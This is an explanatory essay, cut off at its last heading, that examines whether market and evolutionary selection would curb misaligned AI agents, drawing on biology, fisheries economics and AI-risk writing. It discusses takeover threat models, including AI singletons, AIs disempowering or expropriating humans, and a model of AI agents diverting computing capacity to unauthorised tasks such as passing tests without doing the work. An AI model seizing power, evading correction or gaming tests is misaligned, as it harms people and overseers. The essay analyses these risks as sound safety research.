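# Would economic and evolutionary selection limit the power of misaligned AI agents?

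## What is the argument that selection would limit a misaligned AI?

A misaligned AI agent is an AI system that acts on its own over many steps and pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Much of the worry about such agents concerns power. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) argues that highly intelligent agents with problematic objectives would plausibly have reasons to seek power over people, since power helps with almost any objective. One reply is that these agents would have such reasons, but any power they gained would not last. Actors that destroy the resources they depend on tend to starve or go bankrupt, and more careful rivals replace them. If that is right, competition would limit a misaligned agent's power even if nobody had noticed the misalignment.

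The reply borrows from evolutionary biology and from the economics of competitive markets, and its supporters often move between the two without marking the change. Written out as premises, it goes like this:

1. Every agent needs a resource base, meaning whatever it must keep drawing on to survive and grow. For a predator that is prey. For a firm it is customers. For an AI agent it is electricity, chips, repair work and whatever pays for them.
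2. An agent that destroys its resource base loses fitness, or money, or both.
3. Competitors that conserve the resource base therefore outgrow the destroyer and in time replace it.
4. So lasting power goes to restrained agents, and a misaligned AI agent will be either restrained or short-lived.

### Selection, fitness and one formula

Premise 3 is a claim about selection, the change in a population's make-up that occurs because some heritable or copied types survive and multiply more than others. The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced selection to three conditions, which *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates: individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and the variants propagate at different rates. None of these requires genes, so a software company meets all three if it keeps the AI model its customers renew, builds the next one on the same recipe, and retires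 the model they complain about. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) similarly treats the strength of selection on AI agents as depending on how fast users adopt or discard them and how fast developers replace them.

Fitness is the rate at which a type multiplies in a given environment. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) divides it, for living things, into survival, growth and reproduction. Fitness differs from strength or intelligence, and an agent with poor fitness can still be very powerful for a while. The selection argument depends on this difference because it predicts that some powerful agents will not last.

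In a contest between two types, what counts is the growth advantage, the difference between their growth rates. Call the ratio of their numbers R and the growth advantage s. Then after t generations

ln R(t) = ln R(0) + s × t

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a restrained type starts out at 1 to every 1,000 of a destructive type and has a growth advantage of 10% per generation. It draws level when s × t equals ln 1,000, which is about 6.9, so it needs about 69 generations. With an advantage of 1% it needs about 690. The starting ratio matters much less: a type that begins at one to a million needs only twice as long as one that begins at one to a thousand.

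In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of MIT apply the same expression to AI lineages, which are families of AI instances that share weights or a training recipe and pass on their behaviour. They prove that when random shocks hit a whole lineage at once, the expression gives a lower bound on the average time the best-growing type takes to catch up. They count one cycle of training and deployment as a generation and put it at three months to a year. At that pace, 69 generations take 17 to 69 years.

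The formula also shows that premise 3 does not follow from premise 2. The growth advantage is a difference between growth rates, so damage that slows every type equally leaves it unchanged. This can happen when a destructive agent and its careful rival draw on the same resource and the resource shrinks for both. Restraint spreads only if the damage slows the destroyer more than its rivals. Even then, the destroyer may grow faster than its rivals until the resource runs out, and a 10% advantage that lasts 30 generations multiplies its numbers relative to theirs about twentyfold. The careful type then has to reverse that entire gain, which it can do only if it still has something to live on.

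### The market version

In the market version of the argument, the resource base consists of customers, investors and the legal order that lets anyone hold assets. The economist Robin Hanson makes this argument in his Quillette essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023). He expects many organisations to supply many AIs, with several similarly able competitors in each area. When alignment goes wrong, "it is these organizations and their customers who mostly pay the price", so both have good reason to test and monitor the AIs. He expects the worst failures to resemble military coups or managers stealing from a firm's owners, which harm the organisation but usually don't threaten the rest of the world. Where outsiders would bear more of the harm, Hanson would extend liability law and perhaps require insurance.

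Hanson's argument relies on fear rather than on AIs being kind. He says that most people obey the law because they fear punishment and disapproval, and that whoever starts a first violent grab for other people's assets should fear becoming the target of the next one. This is a serious point, but Hanson makes a large concession when he grants that any coalition that believes it temporarily has a majority of force may try such a grab anyway.

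The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense," they write. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it a consequential job. Their evidence comes from self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo pulled ahead while Uber had to sell its unit and Cruise lost its licence. They attribute much of this selection among firms to safety. But a regulator took away Cruise's licence, so the example suggests that markets and regulation together select for safety, not that markets do so alone. As a counterexample, they say social media companies have arguably neglected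 safety without suffering for it, in part because outsiders find it hard to trace a harm back to the product.

Some writers argue that legal rights could give AIs a reason not to revolt. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive argues that an AI with wages and property would have something to lose, since a revolt threatens the whole legal framework in which it holds its assets. In the *Virginia Law Review*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) model people and AIs under today's law as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disempowering or destroying the other, whatever the other does. They argue that giving AIs rights could change those payoffs.

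These last two arguments concern incentives, which are easy to confuse with selection. An incentive restrains an agent that foresees a loss and cares about it. Selection doesn't depend on foresight, but it requires a population, copying and time. Because the two work differently, evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models the incentives of AI agents that split a firm's computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without doing the work that the test should measure. Each agent values both its firm's profit and its score on the unauthorised task. When agents across the economy divert more capacity, firms want less labour and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI work more profitable at the margin, which draws agents back towards it. Pinter calls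 this price discipline. But diversion also raises the risk of a common loss that cuts firms' income and leaves the agents' scores untouched, so useful work becomes less attractive to agents as that risk grows. The same economy can therefore settle at either low or high diversion. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values, and their central answers put the economy at low diversion. Nobody has measured these quantities, so this result is at best a rough guide to magnitudes.

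Pinter holds the agents' objectives fixed. Economists who let selection act on those objectives seem more pessimistic. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) warn that machines that distort production in favour of machines can displace machines that serve efficient production. In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) finds evolutionary pressure against alignment because an agent cannot use what it gives to people to expand.

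### The ecological version

Here the model is the living world, where even strong species rarely wipe out everything around them. The legal scholar Kiel Brennan-Marquez gave a modern statement on the Effective Altruism Forum, in an essay entered in the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest of 2023. Brennan-Marquez, in *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?*, argues that powerful agents with clashing goals overwhelmingly settle into mutualism, avoidance or indifference. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities about as broad as a person's.)

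Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, who would be easy prey. The leading explanation is that the wolves keep other predators away and find rodents more easily near the monkeys, so both gain. People could eradicate bees but have good reason not to, because bees pollinate crops. Swimmers and jellyfish can hurt each other but mostly keep apart. Brennan-Marquez suggests that avoidance is common because a campaign of destruction usually gets harder the further it goes, as the victims retaliate and adapt. People are largely indifferent to plankton. On this account, greater capability would not by itself change the odds of killing, because it makes trade and avoidance easier too.

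The examples support premise 2 in that destroying a neighbour often has some downside for the destroyer, but they are weaker as a forecast. The count includes many ocean species that people seldom meet, which are poor analogues for humans, who occupy the land and run the power grids an AI agent might want. The count also tends to omit species that people have already exterminated. Brennan-Marquez acknowledges that indifference has been ruinous for many rainforest species. Greater capability may well make every option easier, but not necessarily at the same rate.

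The essay also contains little about premise 3. It describes equilibria in relations between species, but largely leaves open what would remove an agent that refused to settle into one.

### Butler's version

The oldest version of the argument, and the most direct about how machines would treat people, is Samuel Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines*. *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed it on 13 June 1863 under the name "Cellarius". Osborne recounts in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise* that Butler later worked the idea into his novel *Erewhon* (1872). In the letter, Butler predicted that machines would come to rule and that people would be to them what horses and dogs are to people. He thought it reasonable to suppose that "the machines will treat us kindly", because they would depend on people to feed them, repair them and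 build new ones. He added that machines without people would be as badly off as people without animals, or worse.

This is a special case of premise 1, in which the resource base is people. Butler also saw that the argument would fail once machines could reproduce, because they would no longer depend on people. He thought people might well give them that ability, since it was in their interest to do so. His letter ends with a call to destroy every machine, so the prospect of kind masters evidently did not reassure him. Lo and Zhao, who open their paper with the hopeful sentence, test it in a formal model and find that dependence favours helpful behaviour only under fairly demanding conditions.

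Butler's comparison with livestock is less convincing today. People depend on chickens and have made them enormously numerous, but few would call keeping them in battery cages kind. Dependence gives the stronger party a reason to keep the weaker one in existence and in service, but it doesn't determine how well the stronger party treats the weaker one.

### What has to be true for the argument to work

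The argument requires selection to act on the AI agents themselves. A very long history of selection has given organisms what the psychologist Donald Campbell called vicarious selectors, internal checks that stop harmful behaviour before it becomes fatal. In Heylighen's example, an animal spits out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. A newly trained AI agent has no such history, so any caution it shows about the resources it depends on must come from its training or its reasoning. For now, people also largely decide which AI systems get copied. Even if selection does act on AI agents, it might not favour restraint, and the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks drew the opposite conclusion in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023).

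The resource base also has to include people. An agent that maintains power stations looks after the people who run them only while it needs those people.

The argument also requires the agents to remain rivals. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares list several ways the rivalry could end. One AI might use a head start to dominate the rest, or several might merge or jointly build a successor to represent them all. The result would be a singleton, a single decision-making agency at the highest level with no rival able to threaten it. Premise 3 would then not apply, because nobody would be left to take the singleton's place.

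Finally, correction has to come before a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a company could be so large that its eventual bankruptcy might cause civilisation to collapse too.

Even if all these conditions held, premise 4 would not establish that people are safe, because it concerns only how power is spread among agents. A balance of power among many AI agents could stop any one of them from dominating and still leave people with nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an AI that takes human property to a farmer who takes eggs from a hen. The neighbours do not conclude that the farmer is a thief, and they keep trading with the farmer. Similarly, AIs could respect one another's property without respecting people's.

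A misaligned AI whose power is limited may still do great damage. In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith grants that market pressure and other factors give people strong incentives to prevent failures on the scale of trillions of dollars. But Carlsmith estimated a 40% chance that misaligned AI would go on to disempower humanity if it had already done more than a trillion dollars of damage. In the other 60% of cases, something limits the AI's power, but only after a loss that Carlsmith compares to about six Hurricane Katrinas.

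## Does natural selection punish organisms that destroy what they live on?

Predators that eat all their prey starve, but predators that hunt the same prey with restraint may starve too. When many organisms share a resource, selection often favors those that overuse it.

The best-known illustration is Garrett Hardin's story of herders who share a pasture. As *Generalized Social Dilemmas* explains, each herder gets the whole benefit of every extra cow, while the group shares the damage. If there are ten herders with equal herds, an extra cow might be worth 1 to its owner but reduce the value of the grazing by 3. The owner gains 1 and loses 0.3 as a share of the damage, so is 0.7 better off, while the group as a whole is 2 worse off. A herder who thinks ahead would at least count the 0.3, but even that loss doesn't affect selection, because it slows all ten herds equally.

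Viruses that share a bacterial cell are in the same position. A virus that uses more of the cell leaves more direct descendants than its neighbours do. If every virus does this, the cell dies sooner and they leave fewer descendants in total.

### The resource rule

The ecologist David Tilman gave a simple rule for competition over one resource. Suppose a strain of microbe grows at the rate

a × Q − d

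where Q is the amount of the resource in the environment, a is how fast the strain turns the resource into growth, and d is its death rate. The strain multiplies while Q is above d/a and shrinks while Q is below it, so a strain living alone holds the resource at d/a. When several strains compete, the winner is the one that can survive on the least.

Suppose d is 0.2 for two strains. The thrifty strain has a = 1 and holds the resource level, Q, at 0.2. A hungrier strain with a = 2 then arrives. At Q = 0.2, the newcomer grows at a rate of 0.2 per unit of time while the resident only holds steady. As the newcomer spreads, it pulls the resource down to its own break-even point of 0.1, where the resident shrinks at a rate of 0.1 and eventually disappears. The winner ends up with half as much of the resource, but the shortage put it at no disadvantage to its rival and was what drove the rival out.

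Now suppose the resource collapses if Q falls below 0.15, as a fish stock might if the survivors became too scattered to breed. When Q falls past 0.15, the newcomer is still growing at 0.1 and the resident is already shrinking at 0.05. The resource then vanishes and both strains die.

The resource declines with little warning. If the newcomer starts at 1 for every 1,000 residents, and the resource renews itself steadily enough that the total population barely changes, the resource stays within 5% of its old level for about the first 20 units of time. About 13 units later, the newcomer makes up a third of the population and the resource falls below 0.15.

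In this example, the hungry strain's growth advantage is (2 − 1) × Q, which is positive whenever any of the resource is left. Overuse therefore leads either to a poorer environment dominated by the hungry strain or to an empty one. The thrifty strain doesn't take over in either case, so premise 3 fails.

### Evolutionary suicide

In the worst outcome, which biologists call evolutionary suicide, a population adapts in a way that undermines its own survival. *Approaches to Macroevolution*, which also uses the term "Darwinian extinction", gives possible examples. Large bodies in mammals, self-fertilisation in plants and asexual reproduction in animals may all have spread because they helped individuals, while making the species more likely to die out.

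Most work on evolutionary suicide is theoretical. *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* describes a typical model, in which a population evolves by small steps until it crosses a threshold beyond which its only stable size is zero. The paper also finds a less direct route, in which a predator broadens its diet, the change lets another species invade, and the predator then dies out. *Evolution of Site-Selection Stabilizes Population Dynamics* models animals whose way of choosing where to settle evolves. This evolution usually steadies the population, but it can also drive the population extinct if there is a minimum size below which numbers no longer recover (a strong Allee effect).

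These results depend on some kind of threshold. If a resource shrinks smoothly as organisms use more of it, the population usually shrinks but does not die out. Evolutionary suicide has also had few empirical tests, and it is hard to study in nature because the population can no longer be observed after it goes extinct.

### Experiments with microbes

Bacteria can destroy themselves. Ratzke, Denk and Gore (2018), in *Ecological suicide in microbes*, grew the soil bacterium *Paenibacillus* in a broth containing 1% glucose. As the cells fed, they released acids that lowered the broth's pH from neutral to about 4, which is too acidic for them. After 24 hours, the researchers found no living cells.

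To check that the acid was responsible, they added phosphate, a buffer that resists changes in acidity. The bacteria died with 10 millimolar phosphate and survived with 100. At 26, dense starting populations died within a day, while sparse ones grew. Less sugar, or a moderate dose of an antibiotic, alcohol or salt, would normally harm bacteria, but here each could save them by keeping the population too small to make the broth lethally acidic.

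Other strains did this too. The team screened 119 soil bacteria and tested the ones that changed acidity the most. Of the 21 whose results they plotted, 5 died with little buffer but grew with more, and another 4 grew more slowly with little buffer.

Ratzke and colleagues suspect that selection hasn't removed such behaviour because a cell that feeds quickly gains an edge over a slower neighbour, even if the whole population later dies. That fits the resource rule, but it is a guess, since they did not put fast and slow feeders in the same flask. Populations in real soil may also be safer than those in a flask. In *Co-cultivation rescues suicidal Paenibacillus amylolyticus swarms*, a related strain had significantly more living cells after 72 hours when it shared its plate with a second species, *Stenotrophomonas maltophilia*. A species can apparently keep fouling its surroundings for a long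 time if a neighbour offsets the damage.

In an experiment published in 2003, Fiegna and Velicer set exploiters against cooperators. The bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* survives starvation by forming clusters that contain hardy spores, and the cells need shared chemical signals to do it. Some mutants, which biologists call cheaters, are bad at making the signals but use those of their neighbours, and then produce more than their share of spores. According to the project page, *MyxoEE-2*, Fiegna and Velicer used three cheater strains, each starting as 1% of a population otherwise made up of cooperators. Each mixture went through five cycles of growth in rich broth followed by five days of starvation.

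Some cheaters coexisted with the cooperators for a long time, because which type did better depended on how common each was. Other mixtures crashed, and a crash could wipe out the cheaters while the cooperators survived, as premise 3 predicts. This probably happened because the two types depended on the signals differently. Cooperators can make spores by themselves, but the cheaters make few or none, so the damage slowed the cheaters more than the cooperators.

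One cheater later mutated into a new kind of cooperator, which the researchers named Phoenix. Phoenix displaced the original cooperators, and its cheating parent strain could not exploit it. But *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* reports that in many laboratory experiments with this species, cheaters have spread rapidly and in some cases caused large population crashes and even extinctions.

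When cooperators and cheaters need the shared good equally, both can die out. Lynn, De Leenheer and Schuster (2024), in *Putting theory to the test*, grew *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* in a chemostat, a vessel with a constant inflow of fresh medium and outflow of old. The bacteria had to release enzymes to digest the protein in the medium, and any cell nearby could use the digested food. Populations of only enzyme producers stayed dense, but cheaters drove the whole population extinct.

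An earlier mathematical paper, *Tragedy of the commons in the chemostat*, proves why this happens. Producers alone can persist if they start from suitable conditions. Once even a tiny number of cheaters appears, the ratio of producers to cheaters only falls, because the cheaters always have a growth advantage. The cheaters seem to be taking over for a while, but then too few producers remain to make enough enzyme, and both types die out.

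### When restraint does evolve

Organisms do sometimes evolve restraint, and experiments have shown some of the conditions for it. One is that the damage must stay close to the organism that causes it. Eshelman, Vouk and colleagues (2010), in *Unrestricted migration favours virulent pathogens in experimental metapopulations*, studied T4, a virus that infects the bacterium *E. coli*. They spread virus and host over networks of separate subpopulations. In some networks migrants could reach only nearby subpopulations, while in others they could reach any subpopulation.

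Free migration favoured "rapacious" viruses, which enter and leave their hosts quickly. They competed better but produced fewer viruses overall because they wiped out their hosts so fast. Local migration favoured "prudent" viruses, which were less infectious and less deadly. Mutations at a single place in the virus's genome were enough to turn a prudent virus into a rapacious one.

Local migration favours restraint because a rapacious virus soon uses up the hosts near it and cannot reach others. A prudent virus lets its hosts become numerous before it exploits them, and its own descendants get most of the benefit. *Challenges in predicting the evolutionary maintenance of a phage transgene* adds that new groups have to form often enough that selfish mutants don't have time to invade the old ones.

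But "prudent" can be misleading here. Bashey (2007) points out that in two earlier experiments with reduced migration, the parasites became more restrained by infecting fewer hosts, but they were no less harmful to the hosts they infected.

Local migration may not be enough either. Nahum, Harding and Kerr, in *Evolution of Restraint in a Structured Rock–Paper–Scissors Community*, used three strains of *E. coli*. One produces a toxin, one is sensitive to it, and one is resistant but grows more slowly because of its resistance. The producer kills the sensitive strain, the sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one, and the resistant strain outgrows the producer. If the resistant strain starts growing faster, it displaces more of the producers. The sensitive strain then has fewer producers to kill it and displaces the resistant strain, so the resistant strain's faster growth ends up harming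 it.

The researchers kept the bacteria in plates of 96 small wells, diluted them into fresh medium every 12 hours, and moved some cells between wells. They compared three arrangements, each with five replicates: all three strains with local migration, all three with free migration, and the resistant strain alone with local migration. At the end they took eight resistant samples from each replicate and competed them against their common ancestor. The resistant bacteria evolved the lowest competitive ability when all three strains were present and migration was local, which suggests restrained growth. In the other two arrangements they became significantly more competitive.

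So restraint could last only if fast growth brought a penalty that fell mainly on the fast growers. Inside any one patch, the fast type still replaced the slow type, but the slow type lasted overall because patches full of fast growers were more likely to disappear. In the researchers' simulations, shuffling the patches that contained only resistant bacteria weakened the effect.

Relatedness often works in a similar way. An organism surrounded by its relatives passes much of the benefit of its restraint to others that carry the same genes. For decades, biologists therefore predicted that closely related parasites sharing a host would exploit it sparingly, while unrelated ones would race to use it up. Vigneux, Bashey and colleagues describe a "paradigm shift" in thinking about this relationship, so it is not a law to lean on. (AI copies with identical weights would be extreme relatives, though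 whether they would behave like relatives is a separate question.)

Policing, by contrast, can protect cooperation without keeping groups apart. *The Limits of Our Explanation* describes a laboratory population of *Myxococcus* in which continuous exploitation by cheaters led to a cooperator strain that could hold them back, probably by releasing an inhibitory substance. In *Pseudomonas*, cooperators make cyanide, and cheaters cannot make the enzyme that breaks it down. Policing doesn't have to evolve for that purpose. In *Developmental constraints enforce altruism and avert the tragedy of the commons*, Belcher, Madgwick and colleagues (2022) varied the make-up of groups of a social microbe and found that cooperation persisted even when members were poorly related, although they had expected it to collapse. It persisted because a mechanism that prevents errors in the microbe's development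 also happened to enforce cooperation.

The cases of policing are probably the most encouraging for anyone who hopes that rivals would keep a misaligned AI agent in check. But the restraint in these cases comes from other organisms that can detect or harm the exploiter. The cases therefore support building enforcement, and they give little reason to expect restraint where nobody has built any.

### Myxoma and the rabbits

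The classic field case is myxoma virus. In 1950, researchers released it among wild European rabbits at five sites in the Murray Valley in south-eastern Australia to test whether it could control their numbers. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* (Kerr, Liu and colleagues, 2015) recounts that the virus seemed to die out, then reappeared that December and spread over much of the region. *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents* reports that the released strain killed 99.8% of infected rabbits. Within two years, slightly milder strains had taken over, even though people kept releasing the deadlier virus.

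The milder strains outcompeted the deadliest ones because mosquitoes carry the virus from the skin of living rabbits, and a rabbit that lives longer infects more mosquitoes. The mildest strains also fared worse, because the rabbits' immune systems could control them.

Roy Anderson and Robert May turned this into a general account of how deadly a disease should become. If mosquitoes pick up the virus at a constant rate, then what matters is how long an infection lasts, which is on average

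1 / (death rate + recovery rate)

with both rates counted per day. Take some invented numbers. A mild strain that kills at a rate of 0.01 a day and from which rabbits recover at 0.09 lasts 10 days. A very deadly strain with a death rate of 0.12 and a recovery rate of 0.005 lasts 8. One in between, with rates of 0.03 and 0.02, lasts 20 days and spreads the most. *Virulence evolution in response to vaccination* explains that the real data had this shape: the strains that killed more rabbits also produced longer infections in the rabbits that did not die. Anderson and May therefore found that the virus did best at an intermediate level of deadliness.

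This is selection for restraint in the wild, and it happened again when a different strain spread through Europe. Selection favored restraint because much of the harm from a rabbit's death falls on the virus infecting it, which in that respect makes the rabbit more like a private field than a shared pasture.

The virus becoming milder helped the rabbits less than the word "restraint" suggests. The slightly milder strains that took over in the first two years still killed 90–99% of the rabbits they infected. *Genomic and phenotypic characterization of myxoma virus from Great Britain* reports that most of the moderately weakened strains in Australia still killed 70–95%. Selection also favoured rabbits with genetic resistance, which probably made the virus deadlier again, since a virus has to be more aggressive to persist in resistant rabbits.

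Selection brought the virus to the level of deadliness that spread it best, and that level can rise or fall. *Metapopulation heterogeneities in host mobility, productivity, and immunocompetency* (Sato, 2024) presents a theory in which pathogens evolve to be deadlier when hosts move between populations living under different conditions, and become deadlier still as the differences between those populations grow.

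A virus that does little harm to the host it depends on can still kill other hosts. Myxoma virus causes a harmless skin tumour in its natural host, a South American forest rabbit. A related Californian type likewise causes only a skin tumour in the brush rabbits it normally infects, but Kerr and colleagues note that it often kills European rabbits before the usual signs of the disease can develop. Similarly, an AI agent that had learned to look after its own resource base might still be very dangerous to anyone outside it.

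### Selection between groups needs many groups

In several of these cases, restraint spread because groups of restrained organisms outlasted groups of greedy ones. Biologists call this group selection and argued about it for decades. *The Meaning of Death* states the modern view that selection adapts individuals, and adapts groups only in exceptional circumstances, because competition within a group usually destroys what its members gain by cooperating. Older writers often assumed that animals hold back for the good of the species.

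The exception requires many groups that differ in how greedy their members are. Greedy groups must fail more often, and colonists from restrained groups must replace them faster than greedy types can take over the restrained groups from inside. A fishery open to every boat doesn't meet these conditions, because careful crews have no separate stock of fish to preserve.

A model of soil microbes shows what happens when there is only one group. In *A multi-scale eco-evolutionary model of cooperation*, each microbe spends a share φ of its resources on enzymes that release food for all its neighbours. A mutant that spends a different share, φ′, grows at

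(1 − φ′) × g − m

where g is the growth that the available food would allow if the mutant spent nothing on enzymes, and m is its death rate. An increase in φ′ always lowers this rate, however much food there is, because a single mutant's enzymes make almost no difference to the common supply. In one large, isolated population, selection therefore wears cooperation down until too little food remains and the population dies out. In a small population, chance can occasionally let a more cooperative mutant take over, but nobody should rely on luck for this.

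Some of the things AI agents will depend on are separate. For example, each firm has its own customers and can lose them without ruining every other firm. But everyone shares the climate and the basic order of civilisation, so an agent that ruins them also ruins its careful rivals. There is only one planet, so no restrained agents could arrive from another to replace the greedy ones.

Biologists have had a version of this argument about the Earth. In the 1970s James Lovelock and Lynn Margulis developed the Gaia hypothesis, that living things together keep the planet fit for life. The biologist W. Ford Doolittle objected in 1981 that natural selection could not have produced such a system. The Earth does not reproduce or compete with other planets, so self-regulating planets could not have spread at the expense of the rest. And an organism that used its own resources to stabilise the planet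 would lose out to neighbours that benefited without contributing.

Andrew Watson and Lovelock replied with Daisyworld, a simulated planet covered in black and white daisies. White daisies reflect sunlight, so they do better as the planet's sun grows hotter, and their spread cools the planet. The temperature stays fairly steady over a wide range of sunlight without any selection between planets. The model shows that selection among individuals can stabilise a world, but it works because the colour that helps a daisy also moves the temperature towards what daisies need. Overusing a resource helps the individual but depletes what it lives on.

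Doolittle later became more sympathetic to Gaia and argued that selection can work through survival alone. Among many things that never reproduce, those that remain after a long time will tend to be the stable ones. This may help explain why observers find themselves on a planet that has stayed habitable for billions of years. It is much less reassuring about the future of any particular planet, because this kind of selection happens when unstable planets fail.

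Timothy Lenton and colleagues have defended another mechanism, which needs only one planet. Life that destabilises its surroundings crashes, the survivors start again in a new arrangement, and this repeats until one proves stable. This is plausible, but it requires survivors, and the correction comes only after each crash, so a species that died out early would not benefit from the later stability.

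## Do markets punish owners who use up their own resources?

Private property can make owners bear the damage they do, much as the myxoma virus lost its host when it killed a rabbit. A farmer who exhausts the soil gets smaller harvests or a lower price for the farm, while the neighbours' fields are unharmed.

The idea that careless actors lose out to careful ones looks more promising in economics than in biology. But many important resources have no owner, and even a sole owner can sometimes get richer by using a resource up.

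### The bandit who settles down

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson explains how restraint can come from pure self-interest. He describes China in the 1920s, when warlords controlled much of the country. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, was known for using his army against roving bandits. Most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the bandits, even though warlords taxed their subjects heavily year after year and bandits soon moved on.

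Olson reasons that a roving bandit has little reason to leave anything behind, since the next bandit will take it. The victims then stop producing things worth stealing. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out will be robbing the same people next year, so he takes only part of what they produce. Suppose people produce 100 units when nobody taxes them, and one unit less for every percentage point of tax. A 50% tax then brings in 25 units, compared with only 9 from a 90% tax. The settled bandit also gains from keeping the peace or building roads, as long as his share of the extra income exceeds the cost.

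The ruler limits what he takes only as far as doing so makes him richer. Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, and expects him to choose whatever tax rate raises the most money. The ruler then spends much of that money on armies, prestige and conquest.

A ruler's restraint also depends on how long he expects to stay in power. If he expects to fall within the year, he gains by seizing anything worth more than a year's tax on it, such as an orchard worth 100 that pays 10 a year. A ruler who expected to rule for thirty years would probably gain more by leaving the orchard alone and taxing it. A misaligned AI agent that expected its developers to replace it next month would be more like the ruler who expects to fall soon.

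In *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), the economist Tyler Cowen doubts that real dictators fit Olson's theory. Olson's settled bandit is roughly a profit-maximiser, and Cowen does not think Stalin and Mao were. I think this is a serious problem for applying the theory to AI.

An agent that wants a steady income will protect its source, but one with a different goal may sacrifice that source to achieve it.

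### When anyone can take

A sole owner's incentive disappears under open access, where anyone may use a resource and nobody can close it to others. The economist H. Scott Gordon worked out the consequences for fisheries in 1954, fourteen years before Hardin's essay on the pasture. New boats keep arriving as long as fishing makes money, so the fleet stops growing only when the catch just covers its costs. In the standard version of the model, a day's fishing costs c, each fish sells for p, and a boat catches a fraction q of the stock N each day. A boat then breaks even when

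p × q × N = c, or N = c / (p × q)

This formula does not include the discount rate, the yearly rate at which people value future gains less than present ones. Even a very patient crew has no reason to leave a fish that another crew will catch tomorrow. If the price doubles or better equipment doubles q, the remaining stock falls by half.

Berck (1979), in *Open Access and Extinction*, found that extinction under open access depends on whether hunting stays profitable after a population becomes too small to sustain itself. If it does, hunters may wipe the population out.

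*The Primitive Hunter Culture, Pleistocene Extinction, and the Rise of Agriculture* (Smith, 1975) applies similar reasoning to mammoths, mastodons and other large extinct animals. These animals yielded a lot of meat for the effort of hunting them, bred slowly, and had no owners. Smith argues that this gave hunters an incentive to kill wastefully, as they evidently did at some sites. Researchers still disagree about how much of the extinction hunting caused, so the case is more an illustration of the theory than proof of it.

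People who share a resource can sometimes restore the incentive to conserve it themselves. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected examples in *Governing the Commons* (1990). In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 barred villagers from sending more cows to the shared mountain pasture than they could feed through the winter. A local official could fine offenders and keep half the money. The arrangements that lasted usually had clear limits on who could use the resource, users who watched one another, and penalties that started small and rose with repeated offences. Ostrom also described commons that failed without such rules.

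Policing can work, as Törbel and the bacteria that poison cheaters both show, but somebody has to be able to identify the offender. An AI agent that could come back under a new name after every fine would be hard to police this way.

### When a sole owner should use everything up

*Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* (Clark, 1973) showed that ownership may not be enough either. Suppose one company owns all the whales in an ocean. Every whale sells for the same price, and catching one costs the same however few are left. The company can catch a whale now and invest the profit, or leave it in the sea to breed.

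Let F(N) be the number of whales that a stock of N adds each year. One extra whale left in the sea raises the yearly catch by F′(N), the slope of that growth curve, for as long as the company keeps the stock at its new level. At a discount rate of δ, this permanent increase is worth F′(N)/δ whales today. Leaving the whale pays if F′(N)/δ is more than one, so the best stock is the one where

F′(N) = δ

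A common assumption is logistic growth, in which a small population grows at a rate r and growth slows to nothing as the population nears K, the most the ocean can support:

F(N) = r × N × (1 − N/K)

F′(N) = r × (1 − 2N/K)

Setting F′(N) equal to δ gives the best stock:

N = (K/2) × (1 − δ/r)

An owner with a discount rate close to zero would keep the whale population at about half of what its habitat can support, which gives the largest sustainable catch. If the population can grow by at most 5% a year and the discount rate is 3%, the most profitable population falls to 20% of what the habitat can support. At a discount rate of 5% or more, the owner profits most by killing every whale.

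The table below shows why, for an ocean that can support 240,000 whales and a company that starts with 120,000. Income is in whales per year and includes interest on the money from the one-off catch. The example assumes that selling many whales at once doesn't lower the price.

| Whales kept | One-off catch | Lasting yearly catch | Yearly income at 3% interest | Yearly income at 5% interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
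| 120,000 | 0 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 48,000 | 72,000 | 1,920 | 4,080 | 5,520 |
| 0 | 120,000 | 0 | 3,600 | 6,000 |

At 5% interest, a company that kills all its whales earns twice as much as one that keeps 120,000 alive. It becomes richer by destroying its source of income because it can now get income from something else. The selection argument assumes that destroying a resource base reduces the destroyer's fitness or wealth, which is much less likely when the destroyer can sell its assets and move to another source of income.

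The assumption about costs matters a great deal. If whales become harder to find as they become scarce, the last ones may cost more to catch than they are worth, so the owner stops hunting earlier. An expected rise in price also gives the owner a reason to wait, because each whale left in the sea gains value.

In *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser studied the case where benefits don't rise in proportion to the harvest. Extinction was still the best choice when the interest rate exceeded the species' growth potential, but only if the stock was small to begin with. In *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, Cropper found a harsher result for species that cannot recover below some minimum number. If the stock is small enough, a sole owner does best by harvesting it to extinction at any discount rate, however low.

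### Blue whales

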